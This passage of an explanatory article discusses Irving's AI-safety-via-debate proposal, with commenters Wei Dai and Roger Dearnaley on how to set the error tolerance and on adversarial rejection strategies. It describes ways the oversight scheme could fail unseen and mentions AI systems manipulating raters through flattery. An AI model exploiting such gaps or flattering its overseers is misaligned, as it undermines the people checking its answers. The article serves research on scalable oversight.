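Even with a known $\mu$, Bob's rule may be far too large to write down. Irving borrows from cross-examination and saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question is known. Cliff says whether he would reject a given answer, and returns to his saved state after each query. A check on random questions from $\mu$ confirms that he doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff must have worked out his objections in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving does not know how to let him build them up during the debate. The proposal's guarantees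 are also less clear when the debaters' abilities are limited, as any real system's are.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which would help to estimate $\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ were known. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It measures how much error the task can tolerate, which may be less than the error people make. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and useful work stops at an $\varepsilon$ of 2%, the guarantee fails without any visible sign.

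Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. He imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the person replaced by an oracle that correctly answers whether any program will eventually stop. Bob could reject every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones. Dai's analogy assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply did not address this objection, which is an extreme form of the difficulty about $\mu$.

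Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error that accounts for tiredness, haste, task difficulty and manipulation such as flattery. He proposed that AI systems should study these errors as part of learning what people value, though he accepted that a system would already have to be close enough to aligned to want to do this well. Irving's division of the problem leaves room for such a theory, since $\varepsilon$ no longer has to cover any error that a rater model locates.
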